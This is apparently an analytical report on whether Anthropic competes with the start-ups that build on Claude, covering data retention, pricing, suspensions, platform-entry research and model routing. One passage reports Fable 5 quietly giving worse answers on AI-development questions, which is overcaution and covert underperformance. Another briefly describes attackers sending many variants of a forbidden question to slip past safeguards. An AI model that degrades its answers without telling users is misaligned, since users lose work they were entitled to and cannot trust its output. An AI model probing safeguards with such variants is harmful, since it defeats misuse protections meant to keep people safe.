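Anthropic has to count its customers' tokens to bill them. If a start-up's use of Claude rose from one billion tokens a month to twenty billion, Anthropic could guess, without reading any requests, that the start-up had found a good market. If it also read the requests, it could learn what people were asking for and where the start-up's product fell short.

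Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its standard contract for businesses, restricts the second kind of knowledge. Everything a customer sends to Claude and everything Claude sends back is the customer's confidential information. Anthropic can use it only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under the contract, which seems to rule out searching it for product ideas. Anthropic also can't train models on it unless the customer opts in to a separate data-sharing programme.

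The terms are less clear about usage totals. The confidentiality section doesn't mention them, but it covers anything a company would reasonably understand to be confidential, which may include them. A founder who wanted to be certain would have to negotiate a promise that specifically covers them.

Feedback has less protection. If a customer suggests how to improve Claude, Anthropic can use the suggestion without owing anything in return. Close customers have strong reasons to give feedback. Figma's engineers presumably told Anthropic what Claude needed to do better in Figma Make, and any resulting improvement in Claude's design skills would also help Claude Design.

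There's no good evidence that Anthropic used customers' data to choose design as a market. Parrott says he started the project to solve a problem in his own work, which suggests it didn't. Anthropic also hardly needed private data to notice the demand, because Figma was telling investors how quickly Make was growing.

### The dispute over retained data

The worry about data grew in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with more safeguards. Some companies had zero data retention agreements, but these didn't cover Fable 5. Anthropic would keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, this rule overrides any earlier promise not to store them.

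Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. For instance, an attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Each version could look harmless on its own.

Companies told the Journal that they feared Anthropic would train new models on their data and then use those models to compete with them. A spokesperson replied that employees couldn't view any retained conversations and that Anthropic had promised not to train on them.

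The first half of that reply was too strong, at least as reported. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that no employee can read the conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in some cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they look. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the data or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

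The promise not to train on customers' requests addresses only part of the fear, because a product manager could still learn a lot by reading them. In June, Anthropic made a broader promise not to use the data "for any non-safety-related purpose". If it keeps that promise, it can't use the data to plan a competing product. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether it does, although eligible customers can now get logs of access to their data and control their own encryption keys. In lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one sceptic also pointed out that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases".

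Cursor, a code editor that competes with Claude Code, shows why founders were uneasy. Its Privacy Mode prevents Cursor from keeping users' code. A user learned from a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models* that this setting didn't affect Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. When Cursor's users chose Fable 5, Anthropic, one of Cursor's main competitors, stored their requests, and Cursor couldn't shorten the period.

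Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement at the end of August, when it released Fable 5.1, after talking to more than 100 business customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. Anthropic announced a system that would keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention.

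These customers mostly wanted to protect sensitive information, so the reversal isn't good evidence that many of them feared competition. It was also narrower than Willing's headline suggests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that 30-day retention is still the default and that the temporary exception is for customers' "own internal business applications". A bank could therefore qualify for its employees' use of Claude, but a start-up selling a product built on Claude can offer zero retention to its own business customers only if Anthropic agrees. So the founders most likely to see Anthropic as a competitor got less from the change than the banks did.

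### Setting a customer's costs

Anthropic can change its published prices with 30 days' notice unless a customer has agreed to different terms. A price increase could hurt a start-up that has sold year-long subscriptions, because its costs would rise while its own prices stayed fixed. Founders might also worry that Anthropic would raise prices to weaken a competitor.

So far, prices per token have fallen, which helps founders. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 cost $5 per million input tokens (what the model reads) and $25 per million output tokens (what it writes), according to *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026). Its successor, Opus 5.5, costs $4 and $20, according to a price guide that IntuitionLabs (2025) updated on 2 December 2026.

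A model with a lower price per token can still lead to a higher bill. Opus 5 was the first Opus model to reason before answering by default, and customers pay for those reasoning tokens at the higher output rate. So two models with the same listed prices can cost very different amounts for the same job.

Published prices also apply to everyone, so Anthropic couldn't use them to single out one competitor without raising costs for many other customers. It could single one out more easily through private discounts. There's no evidence that it has done this, but outsiders usually can't see what large customers pay.

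### Competing with a flat subscription

Anthropic includes Claude Design in its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, along with tools for documents and slides. Pro costs $20 a month. Someone who already has Claude pays nothing extra to try Claude Design, while a start-up has to persuade the same person to pay for another product.

Suppose a start-up sells a similar design tool for $20 a month and runs it on Claude. For each request, the model reads 30,000 tokens, including the user's instructions, the design system and the current page, and writes 8,000 tokens of code. These amounts are assumptions, and real designs could need far more or fewer. With Opus 5.5, one request would cost:

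- 30,000 input tokens at $4 per million, or $0.12
- 8,000 output tokens at $20 per million, or $0.16

The total is $0.28 per request. A user who makes about five requests every working day, or 100 a month, would cost the start-up $28 a month. The table compares this with a cheaper and a more expensive Claude model, using IntuitionLabs' prices.

| Model | One request | 100 requests | Left from a $20 subscription |
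|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $0.14 | $14 | $6 |
| Opus 5.5 | $0.28 | $28 | −$8 |
| Fable 5.2 | $0.56 | $56 | −$36 |

The start-up would also have to pay its staff and find new customers. If it used Opus 5.5, it would have to charge this user $140 a month to keep 80% of its revenue after model costs, a share close to Figma's recent gross margin.

Anthropic pays for the computing power, while the API price it charges other companies presumably includes a profit. If computing cost half of the API price, the same 100 requests would cost Anthropic $14, leaving it $6 from a $20 subscription on which the start-up lost $8. Anthropic doesn't publish its cost per request, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

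The start-up's position isn't quite as bad as the table makes it look:

- Anthropic limits how much its subscribers can use. A Pro user might run out before the hundredth request, especially if they also use Claude for other work.
- Many subscribers use little. Someone who makes 25 requests a month would cost the start-up only $7, which helps to pay for heavier users. The start-up could also charge for extra use, as Figma does with credits.
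- The model often reads the same material again. For Opus 5, Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price for text it had already stored. If the same discount applies to Opus 5.5 and covers 25,000 of the 30,000 input tokens, a request costs $0.19 and the monthly bill falls to $19.
- The start-up can send easy requests to a cheaper model, including one from another supplier.

Anthropic also saves less when computing power is scarce, because each Claude Design request then uses capacity that the company could have sold through the API.

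Anthropic sells a design tool as part of a flat subscription, and it can probably serve a user more cheaply than a company that buys the same model through the API. The claim that it prices subscriptions below cost to drive other companies out is only a suspicion. Bundling may matter more than the cost difference, because even a start-up that paid nothing for the model would have to explain why a Claude subscriber should pay for a second tool.

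### Getting new models first

Claude Design came out one day after Opus 4.7, the model it ran on. Anthropic had almost certainly tested the two together before release. A competitor that first gets a model on release day has to rewrite its prompts, check for new mistakes and decide whether the extra quality is worth the cost. If that takes a month, Anthropic's product is better for that month.

It's unclear how long a head start Anthropic's product teams usually get, or whether Figma could test Opus 4.7 early too. AI companies often let some customers try unreleased models, partly to help the launch succeed.

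After release, the difference mostly disappears for models that Anthropic sells to everyone. Fable 5.2 is available both in Claude's apps and to companies that build on the API. Mythos 5.2, which shares Fable's underlying model, is open only to approved partners. Fable's extra safeguards mainly concern cybersecurity and biology, so a design start-up probably loses little by using it instead of Mythos. A cybersecurity start-up could lose much more if Anthropic approved a competitor for Mythos but not the start-up itself.

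The gap may grow as models improve. If the best model could design a whole app without corrections, even a few weeks of exclusive use would be valuable. For now, though, this is more a reason to watch Anthropic than evidence that it withholds models from customers.

### Limiting access

Either side can end the standard contract without giving a reason, but Anthropic has to give 30 days' notice. It can suspend a customer sooner if it reasonably believes the customer has broken certain rules, or that continuing the service would materially raise its costs. It owes nothing for losses that a suspension causes. A start-up that relied entirely on Claude could therefore lose its product and have little chance of compensation.

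In the spring of 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude's use in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and in certain other developer tools. Liu thought the restrictions pushed developers towards Anthropic's own products. They may have, but Anthropic could also have had ordinary reasons for them, such as the cost of serving heavy users on flat subscriptions.

AI researchers have a related complaint. Fable 5 at first gave worse answers to some questions about AI development without telling users, and a spokesperson confirmed in November that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*).

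Start-ups can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to competition, so relying on one supplier is risky even if that supplier has no interest in their customers. Axios reported that US export controls forced Anthropic to take Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026. A start-up that had built its product only on Fable would have been in trouble.

### Who is allowed to compete?

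Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service", which includes training a competing AI model. Anthropic does not promise in return to stay out of its customers' markets. A founder could reasonably find this unfair, although suppliers normally stop customers from using a product to copy it.

Anthropic didn't write this rule because of Figma, since almost the same wording was in its *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), which took effect nearly two years before Claude Design came out. The current version dates from June 2025, and ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, had recorded no changes to it by 21 October 2026.

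But the rule may cover more companies as Anthropic sells more products. In 2024 a start-up could use Claude to power a design tool without competing with anything Anthropic sold. Today the same tool competes with Claude Design, which Anthropic offers to businesses under these terms. The contract doesn't define "competing", so on a literal reading the start-up might now be breaking the rule without having changed its product.

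That reading is probably wrong. The same contract expressly allows customers to use Claude in products they sell to others, and Anthropic still advertises Figma as a customer that does so. The rule makes more sense as a ban on building rival AI models and close copies of Claude. But Anthropic can suspend a customer's access with only a reasonable belief that the customer has broken the rule, and a small start-up would struggle to survive a long argument about what "competing" means.

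Large customers, perhaps including Figma, can negotiate their own contracts. A founder who accepted the standard terms online has less protection, and Anthropic can change those terms with 30 days' notice. A short written clarification that competing with Claude Design doesn't break the rule would help such a founder more than a general assurance of partnership.

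## Does the record of Anthropic and earlier platforms bear the fear out?

The record partly supports the fear. Anthropic has repeatedly launched products in markets its customers already served, so founders have good reason to expect more such launches. There is much less evidence that those customers then collapse. Cursor and Figma both kept growing after Anthropic began to compete with them. Anthropic sharply cut an application company's access to Claude in only one well-known case, when OpenAI was trying to buy that company. Studies of Amazon and Google likewise suggest that founders with successful products are right to worry, but the affected companies usually adapt.

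### Claude Code and Cursor

Cursor, a code editor sold by the start-up Anysphere, is the best early test because Anthropic entered its market more than a year before releasing Claude Design. In early 2025, many Cursor users chose Claude to write their code. Anthropic released a test version of Claude Code, its own coding tool, that February and the full version in May.

Claude Code, like Claude Design, began as an employee's experiment. Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny built a prototype, which spread among his colleagues before the company sold it. So Anthropic probably didn't set out to target Cursor, but it soon had strong commercial reasons to stay in the market.

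Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, reports that business users of Claude Code at the 95th percentile spend about 20 times as much a month as business users who don't use it. The typical difference must be smaller, since these are very heavy users. But some of the software they write also calls Claude, which brings Anthropic further revenue after the coding is finished.

Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of launch and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The February figure was about 18% of Anthropic's total at the time.

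Cursor's annualised revenue also grew very quickly, from about $500 million in June 2025 to more than $1 billion in November and reportedly $2 billion early in 2026. Claude Code overtook Cursor despite this growth. It probably took some of Cursor's customers, since many developers could use either, but demand was growing fast enough for both.

Anysphere also responded to its dependence on suppliers by releasing its own coding model, Composer, in October 2025. Figma later did much the same when it moved work to an in-house model.

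### Why Anthropic restricted Windsurf

Windsurf, another AI code editor, is a more alarming case for founders, because Anthropic limited its access to the models themselves. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for roughly $3 billion. When Anthropic released Claude 4 on 22 May, it gave direct access that day to Cursor but not to Windsurf.

In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had cut nearly all the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf for Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice. Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that host Claude, limited some users' access, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount.

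Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, gave two reasons that week. The first was the expected sale. "It would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. The second was that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers who would be working with the company for a long time.

Later events fit the first reason better. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire Mohan and some of his colleagues, and Cognition, another coding start-up, agreed to buy the rest of the company. At the same time, Cognition announced that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models. OpenAI was no longer going to own Windsurf, while Anthropic hadn't suddenly gained much more computing power.

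Windsurf survived as a product but not as an independent company. It's unclear how much losing Claude contributed to that. Reports at the time mostly attributed the failed sale to a disagreement between OpenAI and Microsoft over access to Windsurf's technology.

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, saying OpenAI's staff had broken the rule against using Claude to build competing products. Both restrictions involved a rival maker of AI models. Cursor competed with Claude Code throughout and kept its access, so the two cases are weak evidence that Anthropic cuts off customers for selling a competing application.

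Windsurf's case should still worry founders, because a start-up's owners may want to sell it to a company that Anthropic regards as a rival. Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct supply of Claude models when a sale was only expected. Five days is very little time to replace a model that customers have specifically asked for.

### The Cowork plug-ins and the sell-off

Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026. On 30 January it added 11 plug-ins. Each plug-in is a package of instructions, commands and connections to other software that prepares Claude for a kind of job, such as sales, finance or law. The legal plug-in could review contracts and sort confidentiality agreements by risk. Anthropic presented the plug-ins as a way for companies to make Claude work like a specialist in their business.

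On 3 February, shares in companies that sell legal information and services fell sharply. Thomson Reuters lost about 16% and LegalZoom almost 20%. The losses became part of the wider February sell-off in software shares that had already hurt Figma.

Thomson Reuters was an Anthropic customer because CoCounsel, its AI assistant for professionals, ran partly on Claude. It therefore had the problem that founders fear, but it was a large company with decades of legal material that the plug-in didn't contain. Two days after the fall, it reported higher revenue and forecast further growth in 2026.

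Anthropic published the plug-ins as open-source files, so investors could see they were mostly written instructions. Investors may have sold their shares because the instructions were so simple. If Claude could do useful legal work with a few pages of guidance, a company selling software for the same work might struggle to keep charging as much. But the share prices reflected that worry, not how many lawyers had stopped using Thomson Reuters.

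### Finance, science, security and law

Anthropic's later products often gave companies that owned data or records another way to sell them, but competed with companies that mainly sold an AI assistant built on other companies' models.

Anthropic released Claude for Financial Services in July 2025 with connections to data from companies such as FactSet and S&P Global. Banks still had to pay those companies for their data, but Rogo, which sells an AI assistant to bankers, was in a weaker position because Claude could now do some of the same research and spreadsheet work.

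Claude for Life Sciences followed in October 2025. It connected to Benchling, among other services, whose software stores laboratories' experimental records. Claude could search and summarise the records, but laboratories still needed somewhere to keep them. Benchling's position was closer to Canva's at the Claude Design launch than to Figma's.

Anthropic entered security in February 2026 with a tool that looks for flaws in code, and shares in several security companies fell. CrowdStrike's fell about 8% in a day. Two months later, Anthropic chose CrowdStrike as one of the first partners to get its powerful Mythos model for defensive work. Anthropic now also offers Claude Security, which checks business customers' code for vulnerabilities and is in public beta, according to Sacra. CrowdStrike mostly detects attacks on running machines, so its product overlaps less with Claude Security than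 the fall in its shares might suggest.

In law, Harvey is closest to the start-up that founders have in mind. It sells an AI assistant to law firms, and in May 2025 it added Claude and Gemini to the OpenAI models it already used. Investors valued Harvey at $11 billion in March 2026, two months after the legal plug-in came out, up from $8 billion in December. That valuation came before Claude for Legal and reflects investors' hopes more than customers' loyalty, but it suggests that investors didn't expect the plug-in to ruin Harvey.

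Anthropic's conduct looks fairly consistent across these cases. It enters large markets for office and technical work, usually keeps selling models to the companies already there, and invites some of them to connect their products to Claude. It has done this often enough that a founder who builds a popular assistant on Claude should plan for Anthropic to release a similar one.

### What Anthropic says about competing with customers

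Anthropic's executives have tended to describe the company's products as compatible with its customers' success. In June 2025 Kaplan denied that Anthropic was competing with Cursor and said he expected the two companies to work together for a long time. That expectation was reasonable, but the denial became hard to defend once Claude Code had grown into one of Anthropic's largest products, because a developer paying for either Claude Code or Cursor often had less need of the other.

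Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its planned stock-market listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Anthropic's duty to balance interests is unlikely to give founders much protection. A start-up that loses its market to Anthropic might well count as "materially affected", but the duty doesn't require Anthropic to stay out of anyone's market, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

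Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's prospectus also put the value of the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion in 2025 and described the company's opportunity as expanding that value. Nearly every business software start-up sells to knowledge workers. But companies often choose a huge market for a prospectus, so the figure is better evidence of ambition than of a plan to replace each start-up.

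Anthropic also depends on companies that compete with it. According to Parekh's account of the filing, 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. All three develop their own AI models. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's comment that much of Anthropic's computing power "relies on customers who are also competitors".

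Anthropic is therefore in a position similar to Figma's, and has grown extremely fast despite it. But Anthropic can use competition among three giant cloud companies to bargain for better terms, and Amazon and Google own shares in it, so they gain when it does well. Anthropic has no such stake in most of the start-ups it supplies.

Anthropic has some financial reason to restrain itself. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, estimates that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who paid by usage. If Anthropic frightened them all into leaving, it would lose far more than Claude Design could plausibly earn. However, many of these customers use Claude for their own work and don't sell anything built on it. A bank, for example, has no reason to mind that Anthropic has released a design tool.

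### OpenAI and Google do much the same

OpenAI has also entered its customers' markets. Its Codex agent competes with Cursor, even though OpenAI's start-up fund was an early investor in Cursor's maker, Anysphere. If OpenAI had bought Windsurf, it would have owned one coding editor while selling models to several others. In autumn 2025, OpenAI described tools it had built for its own contracts and sales work, and shares in DocuSign, which sells software for signing and managing contracts, fell by about 12%.

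Google's case is even closer to the Figma dispute. In May 2025, nearly a year before Claude Design, Google released Stitch, an experimental tool that turns written requests into interface designs and web code. Figma still agreed that October to use Google's Gemini models in its products. Stitch users could paste designs into Figma and continue there, which Claude Design users could not. Figma was evidently willing to buy models from a competitor, which supports the view that Field's complaint was mainly about candour.

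Google also used its deal with Windsurf to move further into coding. In November 2025 it released Antigravity, a code editor it developed with former Windsurf employees. Cursor could buy models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but by then all three had coding products that competed with Cursor.

Entering customers' markets is therefore normal for large AI companies. Anthropic may seem more threatening because Claude was popular with software start-ups, especially for coding. Its restrictions on Windsurf are more unusual, although it's unclear what OpenAI or Google would have done if Anthropic had been about to buy one of their customers.

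The practice is much older than AI. Parekh compares Anthropic's agents to Excel, the spreadsheet Microsoft built after Lotus 1-2-3 had succeeded on PCs running Microsoft's operating system. In his view, platform owners let everyone build and then choose the best categories for themselves. Researchers have tested parts of that claim.

### What happens when a platform owner enters

A platform is a product or service on which other companies build or sell, such as Android for app developers. Platform entry happens when the platform's owner launches a product that competes with those companies' products.

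*Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite, 2024) explains that a platform owner has an advantage from the first day because it may set the market's rules. An ordinary new competitor has to learn a market whose rules apply to everyone.

The evidence is mixed. Intel generally held back, Amazon went after successful products, and Android developers started changing their plans before Google released anything.

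#### Intel's reasons for holding back

Intel sells the main processor in many PCs and depends on other companies to make hardware and software that work with it. Annabelle Gawer and Rebecca Henderson published an in-depth study of Intel's decisions in 2007. The study covers only one company, so it can't establish how often platform owners enter their partners' markets.

According to the summary in *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018), Intel entered its partners' markets only when their products contained new interfaces to the platform, meaning connections through which other products work with the processor. Controlling a new interface could help Intel keep the system working together. Even then, Intel used its internal organisation and procedures to signal that it wanted its partners to make money.

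Intel had a practical reason for this. A partner might have to spend heavily on designing a product that was useful only with Intel's chips. If the partner expected Intel to copy the product, it might not build it, and customers would have fewer reasons to buy an Intel processor. An earlier study by Gawer and Michael Cusumano found that Intel also sometimes competed with partners because it was unhappy with their products and wanted to push them to improve.

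#### Amazon's preference for successful products

Amazon sells products itself and lets other sellers offer theirs on the same site. Zhu and Liu recorded a large set of products offered only by outside sellers, then checked ten months later which ones Amazon had started selling.

Amazon had entered 3% of the product spaces. It was more likely to choose products with higher sales and better reviews. It was less likely to enter when sellers used its fulfilment service, which stores and ships their goods. It also tended to avoid products that took sellers more effort to grow, for instance because shoppers asked many questions before buying.

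If outside sellers had offered 1,000 products, Amazon would have started selling about 30 of them itself over ten months, so an average seller had little to fear. But popular products would have been overrepresented among those 30, so a seller with a hit had much more reason to worry.

Zhu and Liu paired products that Amazon had begun selling itself with similar ones that it hadn't. After Amazon's entry, shipping became cheaper and demand rose, so customers benefited. The outside sellers became less inclined to expand on Amazon. The pairing makes it more likely that Amazon's entry caused these changes, but it can't rule out unmeasured differences between the products.

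Zhu and Liu explain the contrast with Intel partly by how much partners have to invest. Most sellers can list an ordinary product on Amazon without spending much on anything specific to the site. Some will accept the risk that Amazon will enter their market in exchange for a short period of profit, so Amazon loses less by competing with them.

#### Android developers under threat

Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied what developers do when they expect a platform owner to enter their market but it hasn't yet done so, which is closer to the founders' fear.

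They used Apple's behaviour as a warning of what Google might do on Android. Between 2007 and 2015, they found 31 cases in which Apple released an app or phone feature that competed with outside developers. Google entered the same area in 84% of those cases, and where both entered, Apple went first 80% of the time. So when Apple released a feature first, Android developers with similar apps had good reason to expect Google to follow.

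The main analysis covered three cases: flashlights, podcasts, and Guided Access, which locks a phone into a single app. Wen and Zhu compared changes in threatened Android apps with changes in other apps in the same category over the same period. This comparison removes changes common to both groups, such as a drop in updates during a holiday.

On average, developers reduced innovation on the threatened apps by 5.1% and raised the apps' prices by 1.8%. They seem to have tried to earn more from those apps while they still could. They also moved effort elsewhere, making 4% more updates to their unthreatened apps and 3% to 10% more new apps.

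Developers of popular threatened apps, by contrast, increased innovation on those apps by 7.8% and on their other apps by 15%. Wen and Zhu had predicted this, reasoning that a popular app could compete strongly if Google stayed out of its market and would be an attractive acquisition if Google entered.

Figma's behaviour resembles that of the popular developers. Within about ten weeks of Claude Design's launch, Figma had added its canvas agent and announced Code Layers. It must have started much of that work before the launch, but it had also known about the threat from AI design tools before then. A small start-up with one product has fewer choices, because it may have no safe product to move its engineers to.

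Three kinds of phone feature are a narrow basis for predictions about business software, and a developer can abandon a flashlight app much more easily than Figma can abandon design. The results help show that the threat alone can change what companies build, but they are less useful for predicting by how much.

#### When entry helps

A platform owner's arrival can also bring attention to a market. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016), in *Does Platform Owners Entry Crowd Out Innovation*, studied Google's entry into photography apps in 2015. Developers might have innovated to keep up with Google, or because its launch made more people interested in photo apps generally.

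The later version of the study, *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, covered 6,620 apps and estimated that Google's entry made affected apps 9.6% more likely to receive a major update. The researchers thought extra consumer attention explained this better than a race with Google did. But more updates don't necessarily mean more profit, and some developers may have had to work harder to earn the same amount.

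*Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) also found that Apple's own apps helped developers and encouraged innovation, but the result was different on Android, a very similar platform.

The attention Claude Code drew to AI coding may also have helped Cursor. Claude Code introduced many developers to agents, and Cursor's sales were still rising quickly a year after Claude Code's first release. Figma could benefit in the same way if people start designing with Claude and later need it, although the lack of an export to Figma makes that less likely.

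### How well does the comparison fit Anthropic?

Anthropic can learn which kinds of product are succeeding on its models and sell its own version alongside them, as Amazon and Google can on their platforms. Other companies had already shown that people would pay for AI tools in coding, design, finance and law. Anthropic's choice of these areas therefore fits the Amazon pattern better than the Intel one.

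Anthropic's record also fits the finding about effort. Amazon avoided products that took sellers a lot of effort to grow, and Anthropic has mostly started with the parts of its customers' work that a model can do from instructions. Claude Design, for instance, is better at first drafts than at team editing, which Figma spent years developing. A founder may be safer doing work that needs private data, regulatory approval or a lot of help for each customer than selling a good prompt with an interface.

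Amazon's 3% is a poor guide to the risk, though, because Amazon's site has an enormous number of small product markets, while Anthropic can reach many customers through a few broad ones. The 13 tools that The Information counted include several of the most valuable uses of AI. Entering a market may also cost Anthropic less, because it can write a plug-in for its existing model, while Amazon has to find, store and ship stock.

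A large difference between Anthropic and earlier platforms is that Anthropic doesn't control Figma's access to customers. Sellers who leave Amazon lose the shoppers there, and Android developers can't easily reach Android users without Google. Figma's customers go to Figma's own site and may not know which model Figma uses. If Figma replaces Claude with another model, it keeps those customers as long as the product works about as well.

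Start-ups can usually change models more easily than Intel's partners could redesign their hardware. They need to find another supplier with a suitable model, rewrite their prompts, test the results and perhaps accept worse performance on some tasks. Many products already use models from several suppliers, so their engineers may have done much of this work.

Anthropic's own results lend some support to the idea that customers move when quality changes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) attributes the company's slower third-quarter growth partly to a period when OpenAI's models compared well with Claude. That explanation is an inference, and revenue still grew by 45% in three months, so customers weren't leaving en masse. But few platform owners lose business so quickly when a rival releases something better.

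In Zhu and Liu's explanation, Intel held back from competing with its partners because it needed them to make expensive investments that were useful only with its chips. Companies that use Claude rarely have to make such investments. This makes it easier for founders to leave, but it also gives Anthropic less need to reassure them and less reason to avoid competing with them.

Switching also protects founders from only some of the dangers. A design start-up that moves from Claude to Gemini no longer has to worry about Anthropic's prices, its data rules or a sudden loss of access. It still has to compete with Claude Design for customers, and its new supplier, Google, has a rival design tool, Stitch. If the start-up used an open-weight model instead, it wouldn't depend on either company, but it would still compete with both of their design tools.

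Anthropic has reasons to make switching harder. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said the company needed to expand into more of its business customers' work and become embedded in how they operate. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that Anthropic could use money from the listing to buy software companies, put Claude into their products and block other models. Anthropic might do none of this, and regulators could object if it tried.

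The comparison with Amazon and Android would fit much better if more people did their work inside Claude. Canva, Figma and many other companies already connect to Claude. If a user asks for a poster without naming a tool, Anthropic's software can influence whether Canva gets the job or Claude does it alone. Anthropic then controls access to a customer, as Amazon does when it decides which product to show first. Most of Figma's and Cursor's business still comes through their own products, so they are less exposed to this than a new start-up that reaches its users mainly through Claude.

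## Have software companies moved away from Anthropic?

Some software companies have moved part of their AI work away from Anthropic, but few have said so publicly, and the best-documented moves were not caused by Claude Design. Businesses use cheaper open-weight models much more than they did a year ago, but they also spend far more on Claude. A modest loss of trust among founders might not show up in Anthropic's totals, but a mass departure probably would.

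### Who has switched?

Spellbook, which sells AI software for reviewing contracts, is the clearest case of a company reacting to Anthropic's entry into its market. After Anthropic released Claude for Legal, Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI, according to a November 2026 Forbes report cited in *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Spellbook therefore went to another closed supplier rather than to an open-weight model. It's unclear whether Spellbook saved money or which tasks it still gives to Claude.

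Cursor is a better example of a software company turning to open-weight models. It built Composer 2.5, a version of its in-house coding model, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot. But Cursor released the first Composer six months before Claude Design came out.

Tim Leehealey, a co-founder of the AI company Strike48, complained that Claude had at one point cost his company $30,000 a day, because Anthropic raised the price of the older models the company had standardised on and then discontinued them. He didn't say what replaced those models.

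In October, Hale (2026) reported in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* that the two companies also wanted their employees to use Claude less. Both develop their own AI models, so they have reasons to discourage its use that an ordinary software company doesn't.

None of these companies is known to have replaced Claude with an open-weight model because of Claude Design, and none has published its savings.

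### Distrust or cost?

An open-weight model is cheaper than Claude and outside Anthropic's control, so a founder who switches to one could be doing so for either reason. The replacement a company chooses gives some indication of its motive. A founder who mainly wants to save money can keep Claude for difficult work and use a cheaper model for the rest. One who doesn't want to fund a competitor has a reason to leave even if the new supplier charges the same, and Spellbook may be an example.

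Most of the evidence points to cost as the reason for any move away from Anthropic. On 14 April, three days before Claude Design came out, CodeSOTA (2026) put Anthropic's share of the tokens it tracked at about 12%, down from about 25% a year earlier. The suppliers gaining share all had low-priced open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 still earned more than any other model on the site's list, so developers seem to have been moving cheap, high-volume work first.

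Companies outside the software industry were making similar complaints. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. Mill makes kitchen bins that process food waste, so Rogers has little reason to fear a competing product from Anthropic. The article also cited a survey by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% of nearly 1,000 companies reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%.

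Anthropic's approach to discounts may also push customers away. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic takes a hard line once customers have used up the tokens they bought, which gives OpenAI an opening to be more flexible.

Distrust probably matters more to companies whose products Anthropic could copy. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it may compete with application start-ups from "time to time" in "select categories", as reported in Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from “time to time”* (2026). But a founder who learns this may well have been planning to cut model costs already, in which case distrust could hasten a move away from Anthropic without being its main cause.

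### One request through a router

A company can reduce its dependence on Anthropic without leaving, usually by adding a routing layer, software that sends each request to one of several models. The design start-up in the earlier cost example pays about $0.28 for a typical request to Claude Opus 5.5. One of its users might ask for a wider postcode field.

1. The start-up's product sends the router the instruction, the page's code and the design system, in a format that works with any of the models.
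2. The router excludes models that the customer's contract doesn't allow, for example because the company running them stores requests.
3. It estimates how hard the request is. Widening a field is easy, so it chooses a cheap open-weight model.
4. The model returns new code. The product checks that the page loads and that the field is wider.
5. If the check fails, or the cheap model is unavailable, the router sends the request to Opus 5.5.
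6. The router records the cost and whether the user kept the change, so engineers can improve its rules.

Suppose the cheap model costs $0.03 per request and gets 70 of every 100 requests. Seven of those fail the check and go to Opus 5.5, which also handles the 30 hard ones. The start-up pays $2.10 for the cheap model and $10.36 for Claude, or $12.46 in total. Without the router it would pay $28.

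The start-up has cut its payments to Anthropic by 63%, but it still needs Claude for its hardest work. The saving also depends on catching bad answers, and it is harder to check whether a new page looks good than whether a field is wider.

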